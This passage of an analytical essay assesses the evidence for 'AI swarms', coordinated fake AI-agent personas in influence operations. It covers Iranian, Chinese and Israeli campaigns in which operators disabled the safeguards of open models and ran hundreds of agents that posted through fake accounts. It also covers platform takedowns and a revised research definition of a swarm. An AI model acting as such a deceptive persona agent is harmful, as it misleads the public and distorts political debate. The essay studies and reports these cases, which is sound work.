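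But seeing one retweet is different from seeing many accounts agree. Russian posts made up about 3% of the posts from Russia, news media and politicians in the average feed. In the imaginary town forum, the operator ran 60 of the 80 accounts that posted in a week, or 75%. Eady and colleagues did not measure what happens when fake accounts dominate a discussion to that extent, or whether respondents misjudged what most people thought. The April 2026 experiment in which people changed their answers to match a majority of AI agents is closer to that situation, but it did not test deception on a real social network.

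The authors' reply is therefore more plausible for a small forum than for a national election on a large platform. An operator can use a few dozen accounts to fake a majority among 200 people. Doing the same in a debate among millions of people would take far more accounts, and news coverage and opinion polls would keep contradicting the false impression.

### DiResta on effort and impact

Renée DiResta spent years analysing influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 reports on them between 2019 and 2024. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) warned that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*." The essay is about foreign propaganda in general, but the distinction also applies to swarms, because the number of fake accounts is a measure of the operator's effort and very little evidence of who listened.

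DiResta's main example is a set of six networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. Twitter connected three of them to China and three to Iran, removed the accounts and gave their posts to outside researchers. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes, though one tweet received 31,303 engagements.

In late August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) announced it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Nitzberg (2026) reports in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* that 200 of them, about one in a thousand, had posted in ways that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy. The size of the bot farm doesn't show how many people read those 200 accounts' complaints about electricity prices and data centres.

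X's announcement also doesn't give enough information to identify a swarm. To apply the five-part definition, researchers would need to know how the accounts wrote their posts, whether they remembered earlier exchanges and how they reacted to replies. DiResta points out that platforms have technical data that outsiders lack, while outsiders can follow an operation across several platforms.

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an October article for the legal and security site Lawfare, DiResta (2026) accepted that generative AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether the campaigns influence public opinion remained an open question. The article begins with Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used it to produce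 articles. In both examples, people used AI as an assistant, and there is no sign of agents that kept up personas or coordinated with one another.

In an interview, Georgetown McCourt School of Public Policy's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, DiResta said that advances in agents let fake accounts go "back and forth" with people, which greatly increases what covert operators can do on social media. This is close to what the *Science* authors believe. They and DiResta differ mainly over how much to infer about the tools' effects from what the tools can do.

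### Changing what people talk about

Some researchers argue that opinions and votes are the wrong things to measure. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University about their new study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign. Its operators invent a story, put it online and use influencers to introduce it to people likely to believe it and pass it on.

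Linvill and Warren followed 11 false stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had supposedly bought, including a yacht and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Posts about Zelenskyy had rarely included the word "Cartier" before that story, which was hard to discuss without it. The researchers could therefore estimate the story's share of posts about Zelenskyy on X by counting posts that contained both words before and after it appeared. On average, the planted stories made up about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after each one appeared.

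This is a much larger share than the sceptics' examples suggest, and it supports the *Science* article's point that an operation can matter without changing votes. Linvill added that politicians may react to what they believe the public thinks. A false impression of public opinion could affect policy even if real opinion stays the same, which is the danger the article describes.

However, a share of conversation does not measure agreement, because a count of posts that mention Zelenskyy and Cartier includes people who repeated the story to mock or debunk it. Storm-1516 was also not a swarm. It had a common goal and an organised way of spreading each story, but it depended on influencers and on real people who believed them, and Linvill did not describe AI agents adapting to replies. If anything, its success shows that an operator can do well without a swarm. Paying an influencer who already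 has an audience may be easier than building an audience with invented people.

### AI agents in real campaigns

The strongest evidence for the authors' technical forecast came in September. A New York Times investigation, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), described influence campaigns by Iran, China and two private companies in Israel. US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that the operators had used Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify. In most cases, they had turned off the safeguards and then run hundreds of agents.

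The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated the messages. Officials, speaking anonymously, described this as one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, but they also called the campaigns crude. The investigation did not include the agents' instructions or logs, which are needed to tell how much the agents decided for themselves.

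The Iranian government's campaign targeted Americans. Its accounts posed as ordinary people in large cities, tagged journalists and politicians in comments, and spread memes and posts hostile to the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts, which were active in the first half of 2026. Some of that activity may have happened while reporters were still describing swarms as theoretical.

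Meta's account of what is probably the same network makes it sound much smaller. According to the Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*, Meta removed 35 accounts on its platforms, four on Facebook and 31 on Instagram, with about 79,400 followers between them. The accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. Schroeder had told Live Science that more sophisticated bots would make large numbers of them less necessary, and this network's following is consistent with that. But people follow meme accounts for many reasons, and a follower count doesn't show that anyone mistook the 35 accounts for a movement.

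The best-documented Israeli case involved IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. A US security official told the Times that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts, which replied to posts about Israel's coming election and both supported and opposed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

IntelEye disputed this. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, co-founder Maor Sellek said the company was trying to improve detection by testing how people could misuse unsafe models. Sellek said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given AI agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to increase engagement and were not very successful.

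Sellek's explanation is at least compatible with posts on both sides of the election, which would make sense in a campaign to stir up anger but little sense in one to elect or defeat Netanyahu. Whatever the motive, the agents were commenting in a real political debate. In January, Kunst told WIRED that somebody was probably already testing swarms, and within months IntelEye was, by its own account, running something very like such a test.

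IntelEye's losses are also relevant to the authors' proposed remedies, which aim to make swarms expensive. If only one in ten accounts works, an operator must buy 10,000 to get 1,000, so each usable account costs ten times the purchase price. Sellek did not explain why the other 9,000 failed. If platform defences stopped them, those defences were already raising an operator's costs considerably.

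The table compares the two campaigns with the *Science* definition.

| Condition for a swarm | Iranian campaign | IntelEye |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Invented Americans, but no report of memory | Unclear |
| Common goal, varied messages | Common goal, amount of variation unclear | Posts on both sides, goal disputed |
| Adapts in real time | Unclear | Replied to posts, but no report of learning from results |
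| Very little supervision | Reported | Reported |
| Can work across platforms | Facebook and Instagram, if it was Meta's network | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X |

Neither campaign clearly meets all five conditions, and the main gaps are memory and real-time adaptation. Both still go further than the Russian bot farm of 968 accounts, which generally did not answer people, and the evidence that they were in use is stronger than the evidence from GoLaxy's leaked plans. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, has a separate section on AI-enabled influence operations. The Times and The Jerusalem Post both quoted Meta's statement that AI was now part of automated systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". The statement describes two more of the conditions in general terms but does not show which campaign met them.

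These cases also weaken the doubts that Inga Trauthig expressed to the *Guardian* about how soon propagandists would adopt such systems, since at least two governments and two companies had tried them by the summer. But these campaigns became public because somebody caught them, so they were probably cruder than average. Their discovery shows that some agent-run networks can be detected, but not how many better ones remain undetected.

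The Times investigation also supports the article's emphasis on platforms over AI developers. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the newspaper that no company can shut off an open model running on an operator's own hardware.

### Signs that most operators have not changed

Other monitoring suggests that these campaigns were unusual. The security contractor Two Six Technologies tracked Russian and Chinese propaganda accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. Its analysts reported in *More Sophistication, Less Slop* that the accounts had halved their output, while the number of active fake accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. They concluded that operators were not widely using AI agents to create accounts, either because they lacked the skill or because X's defences were good enough. The operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns.

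If swarms had become common, we might have expected the numbers of accounts and posts to rise every year instead. But analysts can count only the fake accounts they recognise, and counts can differ widely, as X's claim to have found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts shows. X's figure may not conflict with the analysts' figure, since many accounts in a bot farm can be inactive or used for other purposes.

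The research firm Graphika had reported mixed findings a little earlier. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) recalled that researchers had expected generative AI to make influence operations more sophisticated, especially around elections. They found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production. Their subtitle describes the material as "AI slop", a common term for low-quality content generated in bulk. Such operations meet the condition of a common goal and perhaps that of varied content, but they don't need agents that have memories or can learn from a conversation.

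### The November 2026 US midterms

Some US officials feared that someone would use AI agents against American voters before the midterms on 3 November. The midterms were the first US national election since the *Science* article, so they offered an early test of its warning.

X had suspended 13,000 accounts beforehand that it linked to Iran, China and Russia, according to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026). Like the August figure, this total is a measure of effort. It does not show whether AI controlled the accounts, whether they worked together or whether voters noticed them, so it cannot establish that any part of the definition was met.

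The fake video that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. It appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, who previously ran the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, judged that the video was probably AI-generated.

A single video is not a swarm, however it was made, and no one reported personas behind it that kept up conversations or adjusted to voters' replies. The video may even point to an easier alternative. A swarm has to persuade people that many of their neighbours believe something, which takes time and a lot of accounts. An operator who gets a falsehood into a chatbot's answer can reach people through a source they already consult.

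Brandt's article appeared just before the election, so it could not measure any effect on the result. Researchers without platform data could also easily have missed a swarm.

### What the lead authors wrote in October

In their October paper on Africa, Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous swarms "remain primarily experimental", although evidence that swarms had arrived would have supported Schroeder and Kunst's own warning. The paper came out after the summer's campaigns, but those campaigns don't contradict it, because a crude campaign that agents run with some human direction is neither fully autonomous nor proof of widespread use.

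They expected operations that combine people and AI to come first. AI would translate, draft posts and produce many versions of a message, while people would supply judgement, local knowledge and established accounts that others trust. This resembles the forecast the *Science* authors cut from their 2025 draft, that humans would keep directing operations for some time.

The October paper also changes how researchers would recognise a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues name five dimensions. Coordination, persistence and adaptation are close to conditions in the January definition. The other two are multiplicity, meaning several agents or personas, and collective agency, meaning that the agents can divide tasks, share information and change tactics together with less human direction than a conventional operation needs.

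A system can have more or less of each feature in the new definition. The January definition required "minimal human oversight", while the new one requires "some degree of operational autonomy". The new definition also no longer requires the ability to work across platforms. A group of agents that works only on X could therefore count as a swarm, and so could one that people supervise fairly closely.

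A scale suits research better than a yes-or-no test, because real operations will probably acquire these abilities one at a time. But it also makes the warning harder to prove wrong, because people can disagree about whether a campaign with a little of each ability counts as a swarm. Researchers would need to agree in advance how much adaptation or collective agency is enough.

Schroeder and colleagues rely mainly on experiments that test separate parts. Lukasz Olejnik, a co-author of the paper, showed that small language models on ordinary computers can write short political messages in the voices of different personas. This meets the January definition's condition of varied content. The paper notes that it doesn't establish the cost of a whole campaign, and that nobody has tested such models in real-world coordinated campaigns. Simulations with many agents come closer to meeting the conditions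 of coordination and adaptation, but they don't test whether real people would be fooled.

Schroeder and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a study of one real state-backed campaign. The campaign published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. This supports the claim that AI can make propaganda cheaper to produce without making it less credible. But the study concerns articles, and it is harder to maintain a persona that has to answer awkward questions from a suspicious reader.

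Language could slow swarms down in much of Africa because models perform worse in many African languages than in English. Even a grammatical sentence may get a local custom or political reference wrong, so readers could spot a persona that would pass in English. But the programs that detect hate speech and coordinated accounts also work less well in these languages. An attacker could also switch to French or English, or pay a local speaker.

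The paper's history of Ugandan politics shows a further problem with the remedies. During the 2021 election, Facebook suspended accounts linked to the government for coordinated deception, and access to Facebook was then blocked in Uganda. A platform that follows the *Science* authors' advice may lose its users in countries where the government runs the fake accounts.

### What followed, and what the article caused

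The article's clearest effect has been on research. Schroeder and colleagues built their October definition on the one in the January *Science* article, but this is weaker evidence of influence because two of the October paper's authors led the earlier article. *IO Factory* (2026), a paper about simulating AI-enabled influence campaigns, also cites the *Science* article. It cites other recent work on AI propaganda and coordination among agents as well, so researchers were already pursuing the subject from several directions.

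The platforms' actions are much harder to credit to the article. X announced the bot farm in August and suspended the 13,000 accounts in October, and Meta published its threat report in August. All three actions came after January and fit the authors' call to expose coordinated accounts, but platforms were exposing such accounts years earlier. DiResta described X's August announcement as a return to what Twitter did before Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and X said it had acted under its existing rules on authenticity.

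The authors consider access to data essential, but in the United States it had declined. DiResta notes that platforms used to share the posts from networks they removed, and that the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, no longer exists. Jackson told Linvill and Warren that getting data from Twitter had once been cheaper and simpler for researchers. Linvill and Warren worked around this by counting posts that contained particular words, without downloading most of the posts. That was enough to follow a story about Cartier jewellery, but finding a swarm would take far more, because its members would avoid repeating a distinctive word.

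It is unclear whether the article has influenced laws, public hearings or research funding, or what has become of the AI Influence Observatory. A later law on fake accounts would not by itself show influence, because politicians were discussing the problem long before 2026. An official document that cites the article would be better evidence, as would a government or foundation that funds a body with the Observatory's unusual design. Ressa, a co-author, has a direct route to governments through her seat on the UN's scientific panel on AI, but this doesn't show that any government has adopted the proposals.

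### A second meaning of "AI swarm"

By September 2026, journalists were also using "AI swarm" for groups of agents that break into computer systems. In both kinds of swarm, many agents divide up a task, but hacking agents look for flaws in software and don't need personas, an audience or a false majority. Checking whether social media accounts belong to real people would not stop them. Anyone who measures the article's influence by counting later uses of the phrase will therefore include stories about hacking, and a politician who promises to act on "AI swarms" may mean hacking too.
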